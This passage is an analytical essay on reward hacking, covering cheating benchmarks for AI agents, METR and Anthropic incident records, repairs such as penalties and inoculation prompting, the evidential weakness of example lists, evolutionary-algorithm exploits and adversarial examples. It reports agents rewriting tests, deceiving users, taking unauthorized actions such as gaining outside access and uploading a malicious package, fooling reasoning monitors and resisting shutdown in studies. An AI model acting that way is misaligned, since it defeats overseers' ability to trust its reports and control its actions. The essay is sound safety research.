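The rates differ partly because the tests differ. An agent that can't prove an open conjecture has a stronger incentive to open the archive with the proof than an agent with an ordinary chore, and Gui's results also suggest that agents cheat more on harder tasks. CheatBench counts even failed attempts to read the forbidden file. Its overall score gives all ten categories equal weight, so a few categories in which nearly every agent cheats raise every agent's average. The two sharpest drops, for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, are also between different versions, and the figures don't show how much of each drop is due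 to a better model and how much to an easier test.

Still, of the three models that took both tests, Opus 5.5 cheated far less on each than Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Faisal adds that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. These companies build some of the most capable models available, so a capable model can have a low rate. Something they do seems to help, as one would expect if the failures are engineering mistakes.

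How much it helps is harder to say. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted. Opus 5.5 scored zero in five of their categories and still cheated in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research. The software around a model also matters. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 42% across nine categories in Meta's own agent software and 97% in a general-purpose alternative, so much of what kept the lower figure down was outside the model's weights.

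Some cheating also escapes detection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their written reasoning, and concluded that reading this reasoning isn't enough to catch it. Any benchmark that relied on this method would underestimate how often models cheat.

Supporters of the adversarial premise have a more basic reply, that failures shared by every developer look less like engineering mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic did best in Gray Swan's test, but *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, in The Decoder, reports that all five of their models that AISI tested on hacking exercises cheated. They did so in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, sometimes by doing things the rules explicitly forbade. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI report, Rogero (2026) attributes reward hacking to the measures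 themselves and expects models to learn to exploit whatever the measures leave out.

The shared failures are evidence against blaming a few careless teams. But they don't show whether optimization itself is the cause, because developers also use similar training methods and the same public software. Some also train on the outputs of other companies' models, which can pass cheating along, as o4-mini's solutions did. Similarly, buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, turned up for decades in practically everything written in C. Languages that check memory access automatically then removed most of the problem, even though attackers were no less determined. But attackers moved on to other kinds of flaw, so the comparison partly supports both sides.

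### Repairs

The engineering explanation is most persuasive when someone repairs the problem without breaking something else. Khalifa and colleagues tried several repairs on Qwen2.5-7B after it had learned from the contaminated data. All of them brought hacking on the puzzles below 20%, but their drawbacks differed greatly.

Instructing the model not to modify the test quickly stopped it from doing so, but under the stricter wording it also stopped solving puzzles. Penalizing hacks worked better. An honest solution scored 1, a hack scored 1 minus a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and a failed test scored 0. A hack therefore always scored higher than an honest failure, yet the model's real performance kept improving. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on the separate programming exercises from 38% to 15%, even though the model cheated there by copying visible answers, which the penalty did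 not cover. This is evidence against the expectation that blocking an exploit merely pushes a system to the nearest one still open, although 15% is well above the model's initial 3%.

The penalty was easy to apply because every possible hack in the puzzle involved editing a file, which comparing the files before and after would reveal. Most real tasks have no such detector. Khalifa and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which doesn't need one. During training, the instructions tell the model to exploit the loophole, and the developers remove that line when they put the model to use. The idea is that the model learns to hack when told to, which should make it less likely to hack in general. In their experiment, this almost eliminated hacking once the line was gone, but it lowered real performance early in training, and performance only partly recovered. The model also still knows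 how to hack, so its good behaviour depends on no later instruction having the same effect as the removed line.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a larger test of repair through Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, teams of five AI agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix one misbehaviour at a time in a small open model. The ten misbehaviours included deception, sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score on three to five public benchmarks, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each misbehaviour, the researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents.

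The best method improved on the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. It also beat the best proposal from a group of 28 experienced researchers on each of the seven misbehaviours the group worked on, though the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents could try about 150 times. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released.

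The agents were themselves optimizing a proxy. Their improvements didn't generalize when the researchers let them optimize a single benchmark, but did when they optimized several that tested for the same misbehaviour in different ways. Whether the same search produced a real improvement therefore depended on how well somebody had designed the measure, which is engineering work. Some of the agents did try to cheat, but the researchers confirmed this for only 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of the 39 were reruns of the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and none became a method that the researchers reported.

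The study provides limited evidence about frontier models. The researchers chose target models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve, and their definition of a repair allowed for some damage. The model with the best fix for reward hacking lost 10 points on a mathematics test, which was within the margin they had set. The agents could only work on misbehaviours that already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That check matters most, because such training brought out hacking in Khalifa's fine-tuned models within a hundred steps. They add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent might tamper with the scoring.

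Repairs to frontier models have sometimes gone wrong. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic's agents learned in one training run to game a reward by piling on disclaimers. Anthropic noticed and rolled the model back, as competent engineers should, but the reward was meant to make the agents more honest. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating, but that smarter systems might find ways around them. In his team's tests, reminders like this substantially reduced cheating for some agents, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one.

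### What should happen if this reading is right

If the failures are engineering mistakes, a model trained on filtered data in sealed environments should not hunt for the answers to hard tasks, even after much longer reinforcement learning. The adversarial premise implies that a model trained for long enough will find the loophole even without bad examples. Someone could easily test this by repeating the Countdown-Code run on clean data for ten or a hundred times as many steps and checking whether the hacking rate stays near zero.

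Repairs should also carry over to loopholes that nobody had in mind. A model that does well on one team's benchmark should also do well on another team's, and in unfamiliar agent software. Opus 5.5 does reasonably well across different teams' benchmarks, but Muse Spark's good results clearly don't carry over to unfamiliar agent software.

The hardest prediction for this view to meet is that cheating rates on the same tasks should fall from one generation of models to the next as developers learn from their mistakes, even though newer models are better at finding loopholes. Phan and colleagues found that some older agents cheated less than current ones, which counts against this view, although two older models are too few to establish a trend. If developers sealed their environments and cleaned their data and new kinds of exploit kept appearing at the same rate, it would be hard to keep calling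 each one a mistake.

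## The case that lists of examples prove little

Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about why optimization produces exploits, but much of the wider argument is about reported cases. A third reading is that these cases may be a biased sample. If people report only the training runs that go wrong in surprising ways, even a long list of exploits can't show how often optimization finds a flaw.

### How an exploit gets onto a list

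The best-known collection is Krakovna's spreadsheet, which she published in April 2018. She began with about 30 cases, most of them from other people's lists, and added a form for anyone to submit more. She shortens the summaries, puts them in a common format and keeps only the clear hacks. She estimates that creating the list and maintaining it in the early years took about ten hours.

The submission form brought in about 20 more cases, and in April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60. A copy saved in April 2024, titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, still has about 60. Researchers trained far more models in those four years than in the four before, so the length of the list can't reflect the number of exploits. It probably reflects how much effort people put into submitting them.

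An exploit reaches the list only if someone notices it and thinks it worth telling. In one entry, a person connected a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and rewarded it for going fast without hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back. The example reached the spreadsheet from a tweet, via a Tumblr blog. If the robot had learned to steer around furniture, there would have been little reason to tweet about it. Publicity also affects how many examples are submitted. According to a note on the Alignment Forum copy of *Specification gaming examples in AI*, recent attention had brought the list a number of new ones.

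The same case can also turn up in many places. The flipped Lego brick comes from a 2017 robotics paper. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher, described it on his blog, Krakovna took it from there, and DeepMind's 2020 post repeated it with the mistake about the reward for height. A reader who finds the brick in all four places has still seen only one piece of evidence. The entries also aren't independent, since three come from one 1994 paper on simulated creatures and three more from one 2018 study of Atari games.

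Some cases exist only because researchers, such as Phan and colleagues or Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, planted a loophole. Both teams counted the runs in which the model did not exploit it, but people who retell the most striking transcript tend to leave that count out.

### What a list of 100 cases shows

If one training run in 10,000 games its objective, a million runs will produce about 100 cases. If people report them all, somebody can publish a list of 100.

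Now suppose that gaming is a thousand times as common, at one run in ten. There will be 100,000 cases. If people report only one in a thousand of them, because most go unnoticed or seem too ordinary to write up, the list will again have about 100 entries. In general, with N runs, a share p that game their objective, and a chance q that any such run reaches the list,

$$\text{entries on the list} \approx N \times p \times q$$

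The list reveals only the product, so nobody can work out p without knowing the other two numbers.

Statisticians measure how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. When the expected number of entries is 100, the chance of getting exactly 100 is about 4%, so here

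$$\frac{P(\text{100 entries} \mid \text{gaming is common})}{P(\text{100 entries} \mid \text{gaming is rare})} \approx \frac{0.04}{0.04} = 1$$

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change anyone's mind. Someone who thought beforehand that gaming was four times as likely to be rare as to be common should still think so after reading all 100 entries.

But this result depends on an assumption about reporting. Suppose people reported one case in a thousand whether gaming was rare or common. Rare gaming would then produce an average of 0.1 entries, so a list of 100 would practically prove that gaming is common. The ratio stays near 1 only if people report a smaller share of cases as gaming becomes more common. That is plausible, because few people would bother to report a failure that had already been described thousands of times, but it isn't guaranteed.

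Selection can't fully explain these lists, either. If only one run in 100 million gamed its objective, a million runs would almost certainly produce no cases. A list of 100 cases therefore rules out the view that gaming practically never happens, but almost any frequency between "rarely" and "usually" remains possible.

Even the true rate of gaming per training run would not show whether the adversarial premise is right, because gaming can happen only when the objective has a flaw within reach. Suppose one run in 10,000 has such a flaw and training finds it every time. The rate of gaming is one in 10,000, and the premise is entirely right. If instead one run in ten has a flaw and training finds it once in a thousand times, the rate is the same but the premise is badly wrong. A more useful rate would count only the runs that had a flaw to find, but those are much harder to count than all training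 runs.

### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) make a related complaint about research on scheming, which they define as an AI system "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", and her teachers took such signs as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for the same from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and the videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realizing it. One of Nim's "sentences" was a 16-sign string of repeated demands for an orange. Terrace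 asked whether the apes had simply learned that signing more or less at random would bring food or tickles sooner. This explanation helped to end ape language research, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that the behavior it describes is similar to reward hacking, so it would also qualify for a list of exploits.

"Lessons from a Chimp" finds that research on AI scheming also relies on anecdotes. In one famous story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and lied about having a vision impairment. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and a researcher did the browsing because the model couldn't. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

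Summerfield and colleagues' other main complaint is that many studies lack a control condition that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. One study told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and the models did. This is consistent with the worry that models will hide their abilities, but also with models following instructions. Other studies give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing its work and shutting itself down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it wavers just as much, the resistance to shutdown may show only how models handle contradictory instructions.

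Even a percentage can mislead if researchers count too much as cheating. In a study of models playing chess against Stockfish, a strong chess program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that as hacking. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 8%. The study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and some of those may simply have been bad chess.

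A researcher who had worked on four of the criticized papers replied online and agreed with much of this, but distinguished three reasons for running such experiments. To find out how likely a model is to misbehave, researchers need controls, because they can get almost any behaviour by asking for it. To find out whether a model can do something sophisticated, a single clear demonstration can be enough. And if developers claim that a model always follows its specification, one counterexample refutes them, however contrived the scenario. The researcher also complained about how Summerfield and colleagues had described a study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee. They had presented its artificial set-up as something conceded in the supplementary material, the researcher said, when the study had discussed it prominently.

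Many safeguards are supposed to hold every time, so a single counterexample matters, which is a good reason to collect failures. But the adversarial premise is about what strong optimization *tends* to do, and counterexamples don't show how often failures happen. The criticism of anecdotes is weaker against cases like the flipped brick, where we can see that training reinforced the wrong behaviour without guessing at the robot arm's intentions. Summerfield and colleagues cite the literature on specification gaming as one reason to think that scheming is possible. Their criticism applies mainly to claims about a trained model's intentions.

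### Newer collections

Since 2025, people have compiled records of AI agents misbehaving during real work, so the objection that the scenarios are contrived doesn't apply to these cases. The missing denominator is a harder problem, because a list of incidents doesn't show how often agents did similar work without misbehaving.

To avoid the bias of incident databases that rely on news stories, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected 3.39 million posts from X. Each post mentioned AI together with words suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model picked out 183,420 posts that might describe an incident, and another scored these from the transcripts or screenshots. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents, 516 of them with the lowest qualifying score.

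Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 in five months, a factor of 4.9. To check whether people were merely discussing the subject more, the researchers compared this with the number of posts that passed the first screening, which rose by a factor of 1.7. This is a reasonable control for increased discussion, but not for increased use. If people were running several times as many agents by March 2026 as in October 2025, or giving them longer jobs, incidents would have multiplied even if the agents behaved as before. Searching for expressions of shock also biases the sample toward striking cases.

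METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, covers 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit misbehaviour, which removes one selection filter, but others remain. Eighteen of the cases came from METR's own tests of models, and METR chose them as the most interesting after quickly reviewing more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. In this case, reporting became less complete as cases accumulated, which is a condition for the likelihood ratio to be near 1.

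Of the 44 incidents METR collected, 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. Two came anonymously from companies. Ranking developers by their number of entries would make Anthropic look worst, largely because it published the most detail. METR also warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies either didn't report or didn't catch. Its finding that 25 of the 44 involved both overreach and deception therefore describes its collection and can't be used to estimate the share of agent misbehaviour that is deceptive.

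### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic has published the largest denominator, about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have been online. After searching them, it reported in July 2026 three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them.

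It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from reinforcement learning environments, many evaluations and subagents (copies of a model that handle part of a task). A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as severe.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, which supports the claim that such incidents were very rare in these records, provided that the scan recognized them. This figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks outsiders when it can, because most of the transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to do so, and the first scan set 98% of them aside. The transcripts also come from Anthropic's own training and testing, so they aren't a sample of what customers see. The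 search looked for serious incidents involving the internet, so it wouldn't have counted a model that rewrote a test file to earn a reward.

There is some reason to doubt that proviso. Finding four known incidents again is little evidence that unfamiliar ones would be found. Anthropic tried a separate set of monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor accepted the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated.

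The rates were much higher when Anthropic simulated the situation. In an exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the models always correctly described the environment as simulated before they did harm. But the gap between one in 120 million and 80% comes mostly from what each figure counts as an opportunity.

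The reruns also show that a single transcript reveals little about a model. In one of the original incidents, an internal research model realized that it was on the real internet and stopped its attack, apparently showing good judgement. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it kept attacking in most of the runs.

### What the lists establish

Lists of examples do refute the claim that a competently designed objective is never gamed. They also show the variety of exploits. Krakovna has found that people who hear about one exploit tend to answer that the designers could simply have closed that loophole, and that this answer sounds much less convincing after 50 exploits with little in common. No single patch would cover all the exploits in her spreadsheet, which include overflow errors in a flight simulator, a robot that moved the table instead of the block on it, and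 game-playing agents that fooled a learned reward model.

The designers' surprise is also evidence. In one entry, an agent playing the video game Q*bert triggered a bug that earned it close to a million points, and the researchers wrote that the game had failed to advance "for a reason unknown to us". Such cases show that capable people overlook flaws in objectives they chose themselves, but they can't show how often this happens, because cases are listed largely for being surprising.

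Studies in which the researchers knew the loophole and recorded every run are better evidence of how often models exploit flaws than lists of examples are. Khalifa and colleagues did this with their puzzles, and the benchmarks that compare developers do it too. But because people chose the loopholes in these studies, the rates may not apply to flaws that nobody planted.

Developers hold the records that could fill this gap. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let outside researchers search the training data, partly to find out how often similar behaviour occurred during training. Such a search would give a count of exploits per training run. To learn how often training finds an existing flaw, someone would also have to search the same environments for loopholes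 the models missed.

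## Whether searches without neural networks also find loopholes

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, which can be circuits, programs or simulated animals. It scores each one and fills the next generation with altered copies of the high scorers. Because the algorithm needs no human text to learn from, it is a good test of whether selection alone produces exploits.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of evolutionary algorithms surprising the people who ran them. Some describe legitimate solutions that nobody had thought of. In many others, the winning design scored well but defeated the purpose of the score. The researchers think this is probably the most common kind of surprise in their field.

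### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, with their bodies and control systems evolving together. To get them to walk, he scored each creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or a snake-like crawl, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling gave them a high speed. Some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

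The simulator modeled falling correctly, and only the score was flawed. In two other tasks, the creatures exploited errors in the simulator. Its calculations of motion became less accurate at high speeds, so swimming creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts got free energy and shot through the water. Jumping creatures that knocked two of their own corners together triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. After Sims patched these bugs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Sims has posted outtakes of "unexpected methods of cheating" in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*.

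Sims's creatures had small networks of simple functions for brains, so they aren't a pure example of search without neural networks. But the tall creatures didn't need brains to fall over.

### Passing the tests without fixing the program

GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty software, evolves altered versions of a program and scores each one by how many tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

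In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs with perfect scores suddenly appeared, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran, after which the test gave every candidate a perfect score. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used almost none.

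These exploits look much like the rewritten tests in Countdown-Code, where most of the hacking depended on a few cheating examples in the training data. GenProg had no such examples to learn from, since it just alters code and keeps the versions that pass, so bad data can't be the only source of this behaviour.

Lehman and colleagues, who include some of GenProg's builders, report that better scoring or a ban on certain behaviours "eventually" led to properly repaired programs in every case. They don't say how many rounds that took.

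### Circuits that used their surroundings

Simulators and test suites are simplifications, so their loopholes may not be surprising. Two experiments at the University of Sussex scored real electronic circuits instead.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary search to find a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The search could use 100 logic cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip, with no clock or timing components. Each circuit's score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. At first, the search got stuck on a circuit that passed its input straight through, which scored slightly above zero because of a quirk in the measuring equipment. Thompson recalibrated the score so that these useless circuits got zero. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the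 task perfectly.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that only 32 did. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding that cell constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

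It's debatable whether Thompson's circuit exploited a loophole, since it did what he asked, and Lehman and colleagues list it among valid solutions. But his score didn't test whether a design would work on any chip of the same type and in any reasonable conditions, which is an ordinary engineering requirement. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations adapted the population to the new location. The story has become more dramatic in the retelling. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab, while Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over the 10°C range it had evolved in and made occasional errors outside it. He proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, but in 1997 this was only a plan.

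Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a clearer exploit. Paul Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal of its own, at 25 kHz. He had ten transistors and a board of switches that could connect them in any combination. When he rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, evolution got nowhere, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. He therefore rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

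$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\right)$$

Here a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, and k a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples taken over 2 milliseconds, so it rewards a steady signal.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their signals were faint and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which stayed steady long enough to earn a good score. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial. Bird and Layzell don't describe a fix, so it's unclear whether sampling for longer would have been enough.

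Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was connected, because it had become part of the circuit.

### How a search without understanding reaches a rare flaw

None of these algorithms had any idea that a flaw was there. The simplest explanation of how they found one is the number of tries. If a fraction p of all candidates are exploits, each random draw misses with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of finding at least one exploit is therefore

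$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a flaw is as rare as the planner's one-in-a-million terrible plan, the chance of finding it is 0.1% after a thousand tries, 63% after a million, and 99.995% after ten million.

This model wrongly treats the draws in evolution as independent. Each of Thompson's circuits was a string of 1,800 bits, so about 10^542 were possible, and he tried roughly 250,000. None of the 50 circuits in his first random population showed any ability to do the task. He succeeded because each generation started from the best of the last, so small gains could accumulate.

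Suppose an exploit needs five specific changes, each with a 1% chance of turning up in any given try. The chance of getting all five at once is one in ten billion, so a million tries would have only about a 0.01% chance of success. But if each change raises the score by itself and the search keeps it, finding them one after another takes about 500 tries on average. Guided search can therefore find exploits that random sampling would almost never find.

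A search can miss exploits that exist if partial versions of them earn no reward. Thompson's earlier experiments failed because they scored only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements. Layzell's attempt to reward only oscillation failed for a similar reason. He then added a reward for noise, which made the search possible and also gave the radio circuits a starting point. Nobody knows exactly how those circuits evolved. Jon Bird guessed, in a remark quoted in Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), that there was "probably one sudden key mutation" that let a circuit pick up radio signals. If so, a circuit that already amplified noise would have been one mutation away from doing so.

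Not every step in a search has to be an improvement. Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and looked for the ability to check whether two numbers are equal. Under the same conditions, about half of the populations evolved it and the rest never did. In several of the successful populations, the line of descent included harmful mutations, two of which cut the organism's fitness in half. So a search can sometimes get past harmful steps, but it can't be relied on to do so.

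A search is also more likely to find a solution that takes up more of the search space. In an experiment with small wheeled robots that had to drive toward a light, many evolved to spin their way there instead of steering. The researchers worked out that an enormous range of settings produces useful spinning, while steering needs a delicate balance. Spinning was a good solution, but exploits often appear first for the same reason. For example, a creature only has to be tall to fall over, while walking requires a body and a control system that fit each other.

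### When the first repair failed

If the failures are engineering mistakes, fixing the score should end them, and sometimes a single fix has. In one experiment, simulated animals were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. The researchers always alternated food and poison, so the animals evolved to eat every other item instead. Shuffling the order solved the problem.

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jumped, so he scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most did jump, but occasionally evolution produced a tall tower that stood still. His first repair was to score how far the creature's lowest block got from the ground, but some very tall creatures then appeared to jump nearly ten times as well as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air. This fits Yudkowsky's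 idea of the nearest unblocked strategy fairly well, since being tall was still the easiest way to get a high score.

William Punch had a similar experience when he worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched their energy model to forbid this, the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

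Charles Ofria's digital organisms paused their replication in his test environment, and it took him two repairs to stop this. He first gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, so that the organisms couldn't recognize it. They then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication, but only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could replicate faster. Ofria then stopped testing mutants separately. He instead tracked replication rates in the normal environment and deleted any organism that outpaced its ancestors. This repair held, and it left no gap between the test and the real environment for the organisms to exploit.

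### What the cases add

These cases show that a search can exploit a flaw without intention, language or a neural network, and they support the view that selection on a flawed score is enough. Many people would suspect a strategy if a language model behaved differently whenever it was being tested. Ofria's organisms did so, but they were short programs that survived because they happened to stop at the right moment. An exploit that looks cunning is therefore weak evidence of cunning. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers who use these methods to adopt an "adversarial mindset".

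Searches without neural networks are weaker evidence about language models. Thompson started from random strings, which had no tendency toward what he wanted. Pope argues that pretraining gives a language model such a tendency, and an algorithm that lacks it can't show whether he is right. GenProg is a slightly closer comparison because it starts from a program that people wrote and that mostly works. It still found the loophole of returning an empty list, but it had no representation of what sorting is for.

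Poor simulators account for some of the exploits. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which covers attempts to repeat Sims's work on ordinary PCs, was written partly to point out deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines. Better simulation would presumably have removed the twitching swimmers. But Bird and Layzell's experiment used no simulator, and they argue that a simulation could hardly have produced their radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the environment a circuit can respond to. Nobody would have thought to include the radio waves from the computers in the room. Leaving simulation removes the simulator's bugs, but it also gives the search many more things to use.

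The searches were also small. Sims typically bred 300 creatures for up to 100 generations, at most 30,000 candidates, and even Thompson's 250,000 is modest by current standards. If so few tries were enough, many of the flaws must have been easy to reach, so we can learn little from these experiments about safeguards that have already survived serious testing. We also can't use them to estimate how often evolution exploits a flaw, because Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. Layzell's 20 runs are a rare exception because he also reported the successes. Half of the runs produced what he had asked for, even though the loophole was open.

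## What happens when a search is run against a learned objective

Sims and Layzell wrote their own scoring rules, so when a design exploited one, they could read the rule and see what was wrong with it. Nobody can do this with a reward model, because its score comes from a huge number of weights that no person chose. Developers train one because they can't write down what makes an answer good.

Training fits a network to a set of examples, but it doesn't directly constrain what the network does with the far larger number of inputs that look nothing like them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. For 98.35% of the images, the network gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8%. If a reward model is equally confident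 about answers unlike any that its raters saw, a search for high scores may select those answers.

Most of the evidence about such errors comes from image classifiers, which researchers have attacked for more than a decade. When someone searches for an image that a classifier will label an ostrich, the classifier is the objective of the search.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran this search. They started with an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

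$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) describes a search for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. The search was only approximate, but it found a barely visible change that worked for every image tried, on every network tested. In one set of examples, the classifier AlexNet labelled ordinary photographs as ostriches after the change.

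Random changes did far less damage than optimized ones. On handwritten digits, optimized changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, but a network still got 51% of them right. Different networks also shared some of the flaws. Images altered to fool one digit classifier fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time. Random changes about one and a half times as large never fooled the smaller one, and random changes more than four times as large fooled it 5% of the time.

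MIRI's program with 2^8,000 possible inputs was hypothetical, but these networks really were fairly safe against accidents and unsafe against a search.

### The arithmetic of many small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues thought simple arithmetic could explain this. Take a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to push every input in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If the weights have an average size of m, the output then shifts by

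$$\varepsilon \times m \times n$$

With 10,000 weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. If the attacker chooses the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is

$$\varepsilon \times m \times \sqrt{n} = 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 100 = 0.1$$

Whether 10 is a large shift depends on the model's usual outputs. If the inputs are around 0.5 in size and unrelated to the signs of the weights, the output will usually be within 10 of zero, so the attacker can reverse most classifications.

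Random testing would practically never reveal the problem. To shift the output by 10, a random change would have to match the signs of all 10,000 weights, and the chance of that is about one in 10^3,010. Even a shift of 1 has a chance of only about one in 10^23. An attacker who can see the weights can find the worst change in a single step. One who can't see them can nudge the inputs one at a time, watch which way the score moves, and find the same change after 10,000 tries.

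Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them nearly so to make them easier to train. For each pixel, they computed whether brightening or darkening it would increase the network's error, then changed it by a small fixed amount in that direction. A digit classifier that normally misread about 1% of images misread 89.4% of the altered ones. Adversarial training, which adds altered images like these to the training set, reduced that to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate close to 90%. Combining 12 separately trained networks didn't help either, since an attack designed against the whole group succeeded 91.1% of the time.

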